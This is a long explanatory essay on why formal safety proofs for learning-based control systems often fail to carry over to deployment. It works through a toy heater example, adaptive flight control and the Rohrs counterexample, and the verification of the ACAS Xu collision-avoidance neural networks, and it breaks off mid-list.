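# Why safety proofs for learning systems rarely hold up in deployment

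## What a safety proof for a learning system promises and what it assumes

A safety proof for a learning system is a mathematical argument that a machine whose behaviour comes partly from data will stay within limits that somebody has defined as safe. The machine might be an autopilot that retunes itself in flight, a neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers, fitted to examples) that reads road signs, or a robot that learned to walk by trial and error. Researchers have published such proofs since about 1980. Their appeal over testing is that they cover every situation that meets their premises, not just the ones engineers tried. They cannot establish whether the machine in service meets those premises.

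### The parts of a proof

A controller is the component that uses measurements to determine what a machine does next, such as how far to open a valve or how hard to brake. An engineer may write it by hand, or an algorithm may fit it to data. In reinforcement learning, which trains by trial, error and reward, the result is usually called a learned policy. "Controller" and "policy" mean much the same thing, and *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) treats them as interchangeable.

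A proof about a controller also requires a specification and an environment model. The specification formally states what counts as safe. The environment model mathematically describes the world around the controller, including its sensors and possible disturbances. Brunke and colleagues write the model as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where the next state of the world depends on the present state x, the controller's command u and a disturbance w that the controller does not choose. A specification then restricts the states. It can be hard (the machine never leaves the safe states), probabilistic (it stays inside them with at least a stated probability) or soft (a penalty during training discourages violations without ruling them out).

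A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a system has a given property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard setup, in which the verifier takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and the property to check. It returns yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a concrete run in which the property fails. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes much the same scheme for advanced AI and calls the environment model a "world model".

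Verifiers often return a third answer, "unknown". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how an annual contest between verifiers is scored. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The large penalty makes sense because a verifier is of little use unless it is sound, meaning that whatever it reports as proved is true.

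Many sound verifiers compute a region that is guaranteed to contain every possible output of the network, and usually some impossible ones too. If that region stays inside the limits, the property holds. If it extends outside them, the real outputs may still be fine, and *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) classes a method that can fail in this way as sound but not complete. One entrant in the 2026 contest, SobolBox, instead samples the network at many points and searches for the worst output it can find. Its author describes the resulting "proved" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Even a sound method reasons about an idealised version of the network, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that, because of rounding in a deployed computer, a property proved for that version may not hold for the network as it runs.

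### A heater that cannot overheat

In a simple example, a learned policy heats a tank of liquid that must never pass 100 degrees. At each step, the policy chooses how much heat to add, up to 2 degrees' worth. Disturbances, such as sunshine on the tank, add at most 1 degree per step. With the heater off, the tank loses 2 degrees per step before any disturbance. A hand-written rule overrides the policy and turns the heater off whenever the temperature is above 96. Engineers call this kind of simple override a safety filter.

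The proof has two cases. If the temperature is at or below 96, the next value is at most 96 + 2 + 1 = 99. If it is above 96 but no higher than 99, the heater is off, and the tank cools by at least 2 − 1 = 1 degree, to 98 at most. So a temperature of 99 or less is always followed by another of 99 or less, and a tank that starts in that range stays there at every future step. A condition that stays true in this way is called an invariant. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety this way, as never leaving a safe set once inside it.

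The proof uses only one fact about the policy, the cap of 2 degrees, and does not depend on what the policy learned. Even if training went wrong and the policy called for full heat at every step, the tank would still peak at 99. This is why filters appeal to people who work with neural networks, which are hard to analyse.

The heater also shows the difference between an open-loop and a closed-loop property. "For any reading above 96, the command is off" is an open-loop property because it concerns only the controller's output for a given input, and can be checked without knowing about the tank. "The temperature never passes 99" is a closed-loop property, which depends on how the controller and tank affect each other over time. Deriving the second from the first requires the environment model. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li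 and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between checking a network's static input-output relationship and checking the path of a system that the network steers. The verification contest mostly covers open-loop properties.

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) makes the step explicitly for a neural network that doses an antibiotic with a narrow safe range. A network verifier checks that no single proposed dose can push the drug's concentration past the limit, given the current concentration. A separate proof by induction extends this to any number of doses. The argument is the same as for the heater, with a model of the drug in the patient's body replacing the model of the tank. It depends just as heavily on that model, which treats the body as one uniform volume.

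### The conditional form

The full heater theorem is that the temperature never passes 99 if the tank starts at 99 or below, the heater adds at most 2, disturbances add at most 1, switching off removes at least 2, the thermometer is exact, the rule acts within the same step, and the running code contains the number 96. Every guarantee has this conditional form. The example's setup stated the limits on heat, disturbance and cooling, but not the assumptions about the starting temperature, thermometer, timing and code. A reader could follow the whole proof without noticing those unstated assumptions.

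Published proofs also seem to leave assumptions unstated. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery. Of the labels they gave the assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling, meaning how the system was simplified and how far the simplification was trusted, and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare even where a network was part of the system, and many safety claims held only from particular starting states. Li and colleagues acknowledge that page limits and writing conventions may explain some of the omissions. Because the survey covers only papers, it does not show how often unstated assumptions later failed.

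They also write the conditional form in symbols. An abstract guarantee is true of a model, while an operational guarantee is true of a real machine in its real surroundings. If the model has a property and the assumptions hold for a particular machine in a particular place, then that machine has the property too. If an assumption fails, the abstract guarantee is still true of the model, but an engineer can't conclude anything certain about the machine from it. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, compare lists of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which matters most to the people least likely to have read it.

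### Five ways to break the heater

An assumption gap is a difference between what a proof assumes and what is true of the system in use. Each row below changes only one thing about the heater.

| Kind of gap | What differs from the proof | Hottest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A disturbance adds 3 degrees, not 1 | 96 + 2 + 3 = 101 |
| Sensing | The thermometer reads 2 degrees low, so 98 looks like 96 | 98 + 2 + 1 = 101 |
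| Timing | The rule acts on the previous step's reading | 99 + 2 + 1 = 102 |
| Implementation | A programmer typed 98 as the threshold | 98 + 2 + 1 = 101 |
| Specification | Liquid beside the heating element is hotter than liquid at the thermometer | 99 at the thermometer, more at the element |

The environment row gives the result of a single large disturbance. If disturbances of 3 keep coming, the tank warms by 1 degree per step even with the heater off, so its temperature has no upper limit. If the designer assumes disturbances of 3 from the start, no threshold, however low, yields a proof. Weaker assumptions are easier to meet in practice, but they are often too weak to prove anything. Seshia and colleagues describe the same problem in driving. It may be impossible even to list the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic, and a model broad enough to include everything would give engineers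 an overwhelming number of false alarms.

Sensing gaps especially undermine filters, because a filter acts on sensor readings. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of AI models in robots and similar machines, warns that the guarantees of one common type of filter "are only as reliable as the state estimate and model assumptions" behind them. Engineers can measure and bound a thermometer's error, but no equation turns a car's position into the camera image that the controller will receive. Geng and colleagues train a second neural network to generate the images, then verify the loop with that network in place of the camera. Their proof covers only the loop with the generated images, and how far it carries over to the real camera is an empirical question.

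The timing row gives the worst figure. The tank stands at 96, where heating is still allowed, and one full step takes it to 99. The rule still uses the old reading of 96, so it allows another full step, which takes the tank to 102. The reading of 99 arrives only after that and switches the heater off. Each further step of delay would add another 3 degrees.

A mistyped threshold is the crudest kind of implementation gap. The gaps tend to be subtler with neural networks, because one trained network may exist in several file formats and pass through several pieces of software before it runs. *TorchLean* (2026) states that "a property can be proved about one object while the deployed system executes another."

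With the hot spot, unlike the rest, every line of the proof remains true of the real tank, and the thermometer never passes 99. But the people who asked for a limit of 100 presumably cared about all of the liquid, and the specification covered it at only one point. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue more generally that verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when someone has connected them to the requirements of the whole system. For some tasks, it is unclear what the right specification would be. Seshia and colleagues offer no exact specification for a module that tells humans from other objects, and suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead.

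Gaps also add up. Suppose the thermometer reads up to *e* degrees low, the rule acts *k* steps late, and disturbances reach *d*, with *d* no greater than the 2 degrees lost when the heater is off. The hottest possible temperature is then 96 + *e* + (*k* + 1)(2 + *d*). A thermometer that reads 0.6 low gives 99.6 alone, and disturbances of 1.5 give 99.5 alone, both of which are safe. Together they give 100.1, which is unsafe, though an engineer who checked each assumption separately against the 1-degree margin would have passed both.

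The same formula shows that lowering the threshold to 94 would allow for a thermometer that reads 2 low (94 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 99), although the tank would often run cooler than its owner would like. Even the original proof was useful, because it removed the need to worry about the learned policy, by far the most complicated part of the system, and left a few plain statements about thermometers and sunshine that a technician can check. Murray and van Oorschot quote an earlier remark that a formal guarantee is valuable because it concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. That seems right, provided somebody checks them.

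### Four fates of a guarantee

Observations in use or in a realistic test contradict some guarantees. For example, a technician lowers a second, accurate thermometer into the tank and it reads 101. No observation can refute a valid deduction about a model, so the theorem is still true, but the reading shows that it did not apply to this tank.

Other guarantees hold but don't cover what people wanted them to. For example, the temperature at a tank's thermometer may stay within the guaranteed limit of 99°C while the water boils at the heating element. Judging that a guarantee is irrelevant in this way requires deciding what people wanted from it, which is more open to dispute than whether a reading of 101°C breaks the limit.

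A third group of guarantees never reaches deployment, meaning use for the system's real purpose outside the simulator or laboratory. Nobody builds the tank, or the builder picks a different controller. These guarantees have neither failed nor succeeded in deployment, and their assumptions remain untested there.

The remaining guarantees are kept but narrowed. The manufacturer measures the disturbances, buys a better thermometer, lowers the threshold and limits the promise to indoor tanks with yearly calibration. One guarantee can have more than one of these outcomes, and it is natural for a contradicted guarantee to be narrowed afterwards.

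Nobody appears to have counted how often each outcome occurs. The closest thing to a count is *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than thirty systems that have both a mathematical proof and real users. These include compilers, operating systems, and aircraft and railway software, but none appears to be a learning system. Because the survey covered only deployed systems, it could not yield a success rate even for conventional software. A search found no similar survey of learning systems. The claim that safety proofs for such systems "rarely" hold up in deployment is therefore a judgement based on individual cases.

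The ten cases that follow run from the adaptive controllers of the early 1980s to current programmes for advanced AI, and they span the main families of method. Each offers a published proof, or a plan for one, with assumptions that readers can compare with a later record. To avoid prejudging the question by listing only failures, the cases include designs whose guarantees held in service, as well as conventional software for comparison. The selection still favours cases that people wrote about. A dramatic counterexample is more likely to get a paper than a filter that works for years without incident, so the share of failures among the ten is not an estimate of the overall failure rate.

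## Stability proofs for adaptive controllers and the Rohrs counterexample

An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it works. Aircraft designers wanted one because the same deflection of a tail surface turns an aircraft sharply in dense air and hardly at all near the edge of space, so settings that suit one part of a flight are wrong for another. Designers usually measured the aircraft's behaviour at many speeds and altitudes and wrote a schedule of settings in advance, whereas an adaptive controller would find the settings in flight.

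The best-known early method, from about 1960, was the "MIT rule", named after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The designer specifies how the aircraft should respond to the pilot, and the controller measures the error *e* between that response and the real one. It then changes an adjustable setting *k* at the rate dk/dt = −γ·e·(∂e/∂k), which moves *k* in the direction that would reduce the squared error, at a speed that depends on the constant γ. But ∂e/∂k describes the effect of a change in *k* after the aircraft has had time to respond. If *k* moves quickly, the aircraft is still responding to old values, and a correction may arrive late enough to make the error larger. The rule worked well in some conditions and led to instability in others, and engineers could not reliably predict which.

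### The X-15 accident

One of the three X-15s, rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space, carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96. It did not use the MIT rule and had no stability proof. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller raised its gain, the strength of its reaction to a given error, until the control surfaces began to tremble slightly. The tremble showed that the loop was close to instability, and the controller then adjusted the gain to keep the tremble small.

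This worked rather well. The designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data, and the aircraft handled better during re-entry than the two X-15s with fixed settings. Thompson and Welsh, NASA engineers who reviewed such systems in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, add that nobody had seriously tried to optimise them. But the gain often drifted from the critical value, and NASA reports two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large, slow signals had saturated the electronics and prevented the part that adjusted the gain from detecting the tremble, so it kept raising the gain.

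On 15 November 1967, on the controller's 65th flight, the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experimental probe disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported malfunction lights, while ground control kept saying that the flight looked good. The main attitude instrument had two display modes, and Adams seems to have mistaken one for the other. The aircraft drifted sideways and went into a spin. Adams recovered from the spin into an upside-down dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces to their limits at full speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

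Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing precipitated the accident and that the loads from the controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They also blame management, which had not required environmental tests of the probe, and ground control, which could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it. They think Adams forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also describe electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions. The adaptive controller was the last of several causes. The crash did not contradict a guarantee, because nobody had proved anything about the controller, but it drew attention to the lack of one. According to Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, the crash caused "a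 great deal of concern about the viability of adaptive control". Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* that, as of 2014, it was the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

### Model reference adaptive control

In the 1970s theorists concentrated on designs whose stability they could prove, above all model reference adaptive control. A small example contains most of the idea. Suppose that the plant, the engineers' word for the thing under control, obeys

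dy/dt = a·y + u

where *y* is the measured output, *u* is the command and *a* is a fixed number that the designer does not know. A reference model describes the response that the designer wants, here dy_m/dt = −y_m + r, where *r* is the pilot's input. The controller sends u = −k·y + r. If *k* happened to equal a + 1, the unknown *a* would cancel and the plant would behave exactly like the model. Call that ideal value k*.

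The controller starts from a guess at *k* and updates it by the rule dk/dt = e·y, where e = y − y_m. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives de/dt = −e − (k − k*)·y. Now define V = ½e² + ½(k − k*)², which measures how far the system is from perfect. Its rate of change is

e·(−e − (k − k*)·y) + (k − k*)·e·y = −e²

The terms containing the unknown k* cancel, so V never increases. The error and the setting therefore stay bounded, whatever the value of *a*. A short further argument shows that the error shrinks to zero for any bounded input.

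Between 1978 and 1980, several groups proved comparable theorems for plants with many unknown parameters, where the controller can measure only the output. *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues, 2011) states the guarantee for one typical algorithm: every signal in the loop stays bounded, and the error goes to zero for any bounded input. If the input also varies richly enough, the controller's settings converge to their ideal values. These theorems were a large advance over the MIT rule because they put no limit on how fast the controller could adapt.

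### What the proofs assumed

The cancellation in the example works only because a change in *k* affects de/dt immediately. If an actuator responds with a lag, the equation for *e* changes and the unwanted terms no longer cancel. The published theorems handled this by assuming the designer knew the plant's relative degree.

Engineers describe a linear plant by its transfer function, a ratio of two polynomials in a variable *s*. The roots of the denominator are the plant's poles, the roots of the numerator are its zeros, and the relative degree is the number of poles minus the number of zeros. The relative degree is roughly the number of stages of accumulation between command and output. An accelerator pedal is one stage away from a car's speed and two from its position. Each stage delays fast signals by up to a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees of phase.

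A designer who knows the relative degree can arrange the adaptive loop so that the path from correction to error is strictly positive real, which means it shifts the phase of a signal by less than 90 degrees at every frequency. The update rule has a matching property called passivity, which means that the product of its input and output, summed over time, never falls below a fixed level. A loop that joins a strictly positive real part to a passive part is stable no matter how strongly the passive part reacts. The proofs relied on this result because it meant theorists did not have to work out how strongly the update rule could react.

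### The 1982 counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) argued in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that no real machine satisfies the key assumption of the stability proofs, which is that the plant's number of poles has a known upper limit. Lena Valavani had co-written one of those proofs in 1978. Metal flexes, actuators lag and signals take time to travel, so every plant has some fast behaviour that the designer's model leaves out, and no upper limit exists on its number of poles. Real outputs also carry small disturbances, such as mains hum, which the theorems ignored.

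They then showed that the update rule contains what they called an infinite-gain operator. In general form, it takes the error *e* and produces a correction w·∫w·e dt, where *w* is a signal the controller measures. Suppose that e = A·sin ωt and w = b + c·sin ωt. The product w·e has a constant part, Ac/2, because the square of a sine averages one half. Its integral grows like (Ac/2)·t, so the correction includes the term (Ac²/2)·t·sin ωt. This is the original error multiplied by c²t/2, which grows without limit. The growth is harmless while the rest of the loop is positive real, but when the plant has unmodelled lags, it can cause instability in two ways.

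In one type of failure, the unmodelled lags add up to 180 degrees, or half a cycle, at some frequency, so a correction that should oppose the error reinforces it. If the pilot's input or a disturbance contains that frequency, the error grows slowly until the loop's total gain passes 1, and then very quickly.

The other involves drift, which the small example also shows. If the pilot asks for zero, then y_m = 0 and the update rule becomes dk/dt = y². A square is never negative, so *k* can only rise. Without disturbances, *y* dies away and *k* stops rising. But if the sensor has a small constant offset, the reading never quite settles at zero unless *a* is zero, and *k* rises forever, though more and more slowly. A large *k* does no harm in the example because the plant reacts at once, but in a plant with extra lag, a large enough gain always causes instability.

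For their simulations Rohrs and colleagues used the plant

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

and a controller designed for the first factor alone. The second factor looks innocuous. It leaves steady signals unchanged, barely oscillates and settles about fifteen times faster than the first. The reference model was 3/(s + 3). Frequencies in the table are in radians per second, so 16.1 is about 2.6 cycles per second.

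| Pilot's input | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8.0t | None | Stable |
| 0.3 | 5.59 × 10⁻⁶ sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 0.3 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ sin 5.0t | Gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | Constant 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Gain drifts, then unstable |

This loop's lag reaches 180 degrees at a frequency of 16.1. At 8.0 the lag is only 133 degrees, and the controller still worked. The drift runs are more worrying, since a designer can keep certain frequencies out of the pilot's input but cannot prevent disturbances. In those runs the output seemed to settle while the feedback gain kept rising, so someone watching only the output would have had little warning of instability. The gain started at 0.65, and a standard stability test on the equations puts its limit at about 17.

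Rohrs and colleagues reported similar failures for the other main algorithms of the time, and found that filtering the output or the error, as others had suggested, did not prevent them. They concluded that unless someone solved these problems, existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives to other methods of control".

### The dispute

The paper set off what Dobrokhodov and colleagues call an "ideological controversy". Brian Anderson, a control theorist, replied much later in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and Their Resolution* (2005). He pointed out that the relative-degree assumption is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a plant that violates it may still be stable. He also observed that working adaptive controllers already existed when the original paper appeared, and that the sweeping claim against them was later tempered.

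One of the 1982 simulations, the stable run at 8.0 radians per second, supports Anderson. The plant has three poles and no zeros, so its relative degree is 3, but the controller assumed a relative degree of 1 in every run, including this one. Rohrs and colleagues wrote that physical systems in general "will eventually become unstable". That conclusion was too strong, because the wrong frequency or a persistent disturbance caused the instability in their examples.

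Rohrs and his colleagues were right, though, on the narrower point that the stability theorems gave no reason to trust adaptive controllers on real machines. The theorems had appeared to give one, but every real machine violates their assumptions. Adaptive controllers that worked in 1982 did so because of their designers' testing and experience. The counterexample was a simulation, so it showed the guarantee failing under realistic assumptions, not in a deployed controller.

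### Bursting, and how little "bounded" promises

Adaptive controllers also failed through what engineers call bursting, in which a loop runs steadily for a long time, oscillates violently for a short while and then settles again. During the steady stretch, the signals carry too little information to determine the controller's settings, so the settings drift. When they drift into an unstable region, the loop starts to oscillate. The oscillation gives the controller enough information to find good settings again.

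A burst need not contradict the theorem, which guarantees that signals stay bounded but doesn't give the bound. Anderson's example was an electric current, which can be bounded and still large enough to destroy the equipment. In the small example, V never increases, so an error that starts at zero can never exceed the initial gap between *k* and k*. But nobody knows k*, so nobody can calculate this bound before switching the controller on. Requiring only that signals stay bounded was too weak a specification. This defect is separate from the one that Rohrs and colleagues found, and better knowledge of the plant's relative degree would not fix it.

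### Robust adaptive control

Theorists spent much of the 1980s changing the update rule to tolerate lags and disturbances. A dead zone stops the updates whenever the error is smaller than the expected disturbance. Projection keeps each setting within a preset range. Normalisation divides the update by the size of the measured signals, so that large signals cannot cause violent changes. Leakage steadily pulls the settings back towards zero. In the small example, dk/dt = e·y becomes dk/dt = e·y − σ·k for some small positive σ. A variant, the e-modification, makes the pull proportional to the size of the error.

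Leakage stops the drift but introduces a steady error. With a = 1, a constant input of 1 and no disturbance, the original rule brings the output to exactly 1. With σ = 0.1, the output settles near 1.16 because the leak keeps pulling *k* below the value needed for an output of 1. Nguyen describes this as a general trade-off, in which robust designs no longer guarantee that the error goes to zero, only that it stays within some range.

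As the speed of adaptation increases, the time delay that a standard adaptive loop can tolerate falls towards zero. In one plant simulated in the same paper, a delay of 0.002 seconds was enough to cause instability. Nguyen's modification tolerated up to about 0.28 seconds on that plant, but its output settled at 1.5 when the target was 1. The stability proof also adds a premise that the designer knows an upper bound on the size of the unknown part of the plant when that part could itself cause instability. Engineers can often bound what they cannot measure precisely, so this premise is easier to justify than exact knowledge of the relative degree.

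### L1 adaptive control in flight

L1 adaptive control, a method from the 2000s, is meant to quantify the transient behaviour that the early theorems left open. It lumps everything unknown about the plant into one signal, estimates that signal very fast, and uses a low-pass filter to correct only for the slow part. The estimator can therefore run as fast as the computer allows without sending fast commands to the machine. The theorem bounds the distance, from the first moment on, between the real system and an ideal version in which the uncertainty is known exactly. Faster adaptation tightens the bound. The theorem requires that a certain combination of filter, model and plant be stable, and that the disturbance not react too strongly to the plant's output.

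Dobrokhodov and colleagues tested the method on a small drone, using Rohrs's example as the benchmark. The team included Valavani and two of the main developers of L1 theory. They first ran an ordinary adaptive controller on top of the drone's commercial autopilot, with its output passing through an artificial lag, and found that the total lag reached 180 degrees at about 1.6 radians per second.

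In simulations with the real flight computer, the ordinary controller followed slow inputs well. At 1 radian per second it burst for about 20 seconds, commanding turn rates of 100 degrees per second, and at 1.6 it became unstable. The autopilot's built-in command limits kept the simulated aircraft safe during the burst, like a modest version of the backup controllers covered in a later section. The flight tests reproduced the drift at 1.6. In real turbulence the settings diverged slowly even without the artificial lag. This is probably the most revealing result in the paper, because nobody had arranged it.

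With the e-modification, the drone stayed stable at 1.6 but could not follow even the constant part of the input. The L1 controller also stayed stable, and it followed the constant part. As the theory predicts, it did not follow the oscillation, which was well above its filter's cutoff of 0.6 radians per second. On another flight, turbulence pushed the L1 controller's estimate against limits the designers had set too tight, and the commands oscillated for about three seconds.

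These are good results for L1 control, although they come from its developers and from one small aircraft. They also test behaviour more than they test the theorem. The team reports checking the two conditions for a model of the drone without the artificial lag, so the check does not show that the guarantee covered the flights at 1.6. The loop that failed in the benchmark was an unmodified design that few engineers would have chosen by 2011.

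In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the 1967 X-15 flight, modelling the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. Their copy of the MH-96 lost control, while their "provably correct" replacement recovered and finished the manoeuvre. They infer that with such controllers all of the programme's 200 or so flights, "without a single exception", would have been safe. That goes far beyond the proof, which concerns simplified equations with weakened actuators and known limits on their travel, and does not cover misleading instruments or a ground crew that misses the warning signs. The simulation reproduced neither the excessive wing-rocking nor the pilot's recovery from the spin, and it ignored how the sensors behave. A better controller might well have saved Adams, particularly in the last half-minute, but the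 evidence supports only a claim about one reconstructed fault.

### Obstacles to certification

Engineers had flight-tested adaptive autopilots on guided munitions by 2006. For passenger aircraft and other safety-critical uses, Dobrokhodov and colleagues still listed basic obstacles in 2011. The response of an adaptive loop was hard to predict, methods for proving its robustness and performance were limited, and designers had no systematic way to trade speed of adaptation against safety margins. Conventional flight controllers come with such margins, which state how much extra gain or delay the loop can stand. They are well defined for a loop with fixed settings, and much less so for one whose settings change during the flight. (Aviation's rules for machine learning raise related problems, which the next section takes up.)

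Dobrokhodov and colleagues write that designers commonly filled the gap with many randomised simulations or with trial and error. The team also used trial and error to tune the ordinary adaptive controller for its own benchmark.

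## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

An adaptive controller keeps changing in flight, which makes it hard to analyse. Engineers can instead train a neural network once and freeze it, so that a verifier can examine the same weights the aircraft will use. One of the most studied examples is a set of small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, began developing ACAS X to succeed it. The ACAS Xa version gives vertical advice to the pilots of crewed aircraft. The early prototype of ACAS Xu gave only turn advice.

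### From one table to 45 networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype's seven inputs. Five concern the horizontal geometry: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its bearing, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

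Designers computed the advice in advance with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. They gave near-collisions a large penalty and alerts a small one, because pilots dislike needless alerts. An algorithm then scored every action in every situation on a grid, and the designers stored the scores in a table.

The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. They used 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Together, the networks needed less than 3 megabytes.

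Engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network produces an output for every point in a continuous range of inputs, and no number of simulations can test every point.

### How Reluplex proves a property

The only non-linear operation in the networks is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For example, a toy network might have one input *x* and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), with the claim that *y* never exceeds 2 when *x* is between −1 and 2. A verifier searches for a violation in four cases, because each of the two ReLUs can be in only two states.

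| ReLU(x) | ReLU(1 − x) | Range of x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 0 to 1 | y = 1 |
| Active | Zero | 1 to 2 | y = x, at most 2 |
| Zero | Active | −1 to 0 | y = 1 − x, at most 2 |
| Zero | Zero | None | None |

Everything within each case is linear, so linear programming, a standard method for problems made of linear inequalities, can determine whether a violation exists. None of the four cases contains one, which proves the claim for infinitely many inputs. If the claim had been that *y* never exceeds 1.5, the search could have returned x = 2 as a counterexample.

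Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2³⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU states, too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by extending the simplex method, a linear programming algorithm that starts with values that violate some constraints and corrects them step by step. It similarly lets a ReLU's output temporarily not match its input, then corrects the mismatch. It splits the problem into two cases only after correcting the same ReLU five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, which often shows that a ReLU can be in only one state. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to determine the states of the rest.

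They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so some queries will probably always take extremely long. Their program used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could cause it to report a false property as proved. The next section covers this problem.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many networks.

| Property | Networks | Result |
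|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder dead ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder dead ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
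| Four properties of single networks, such as "strong right" for a nearby intruder approaching from the left | 1 each | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

The 35 refutations mattered little. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may score "clear of conflict" badly even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the fault was in the specification. The refutation in the last row was more useful because it confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations. The team planned to retrain the network.

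These results were impressive for 2017 because earlier dedicated tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. But all ten properties are open-loop, so they don't account for the motion of the aircraft.

### Why a turn does not guarantee a miss

The property about an intruder approaching from dead ahead covers only situations in which the drone has less than a second to avoid a collision. Its formal version requires the intruder to be between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The two aircraft therefore close at 1,940 feet per second or faster, and even from 1,800 feet they meet within about 0.93 seconds. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees (0.052 radians) per second moves the drone sideways by only about ½ × 980 × 0.052 × 0.93² ≈ 22 feet.

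Aviation engineers define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. At equal altitudes, the drone in this example cannot avoid one, whatever the network outputs. The network still satisfies the property, but so would a network that always turned the wrong way, because the property rules out only the output "clear of conflict". Whether the aircraft miss each other depends on what the network did many seconds earlier, at distances the property does not cover.

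Julian and Kochenderfer, who had both worked on Reluplex, call such properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). For closed-loop proofs, they built two simplified systems, one for vertical advisories and one for horizontal. They divided the possible situations into small cells, used a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each cell, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach a second later. If repeating this never leads to a near-collision, the system is safe under the assumed limits on how the aircraft move.

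Both systems have been proved safe under tight limits. The horizontal proof fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet, but it failed when the turn rates could vary slightly. After the networks were retrained to alert more often, the system could be proved safe with turn rates varying by 0.2 degrees per second. No safety proof succeeded with position errors of up to 5% of the distance. These failures do not establish that the system is dangerous, because the method is sound but not complete and can fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

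The vertical system tolerated more variation in the pilot's response. But with a three-second delay, its network could keep reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an older instruction. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored the proof. Verification improved the design in this case, although neither system was the real ACAS Xu.

### Tracing collisions backwards

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 prototype networks themselves, over their full range of speeds. Their assumptions were generous:

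- The sensors are perfect.
- The drone obeys each advisory exactly and immediately.
- The drone keeps a constant speed and turns at exactly the advised rate.
- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

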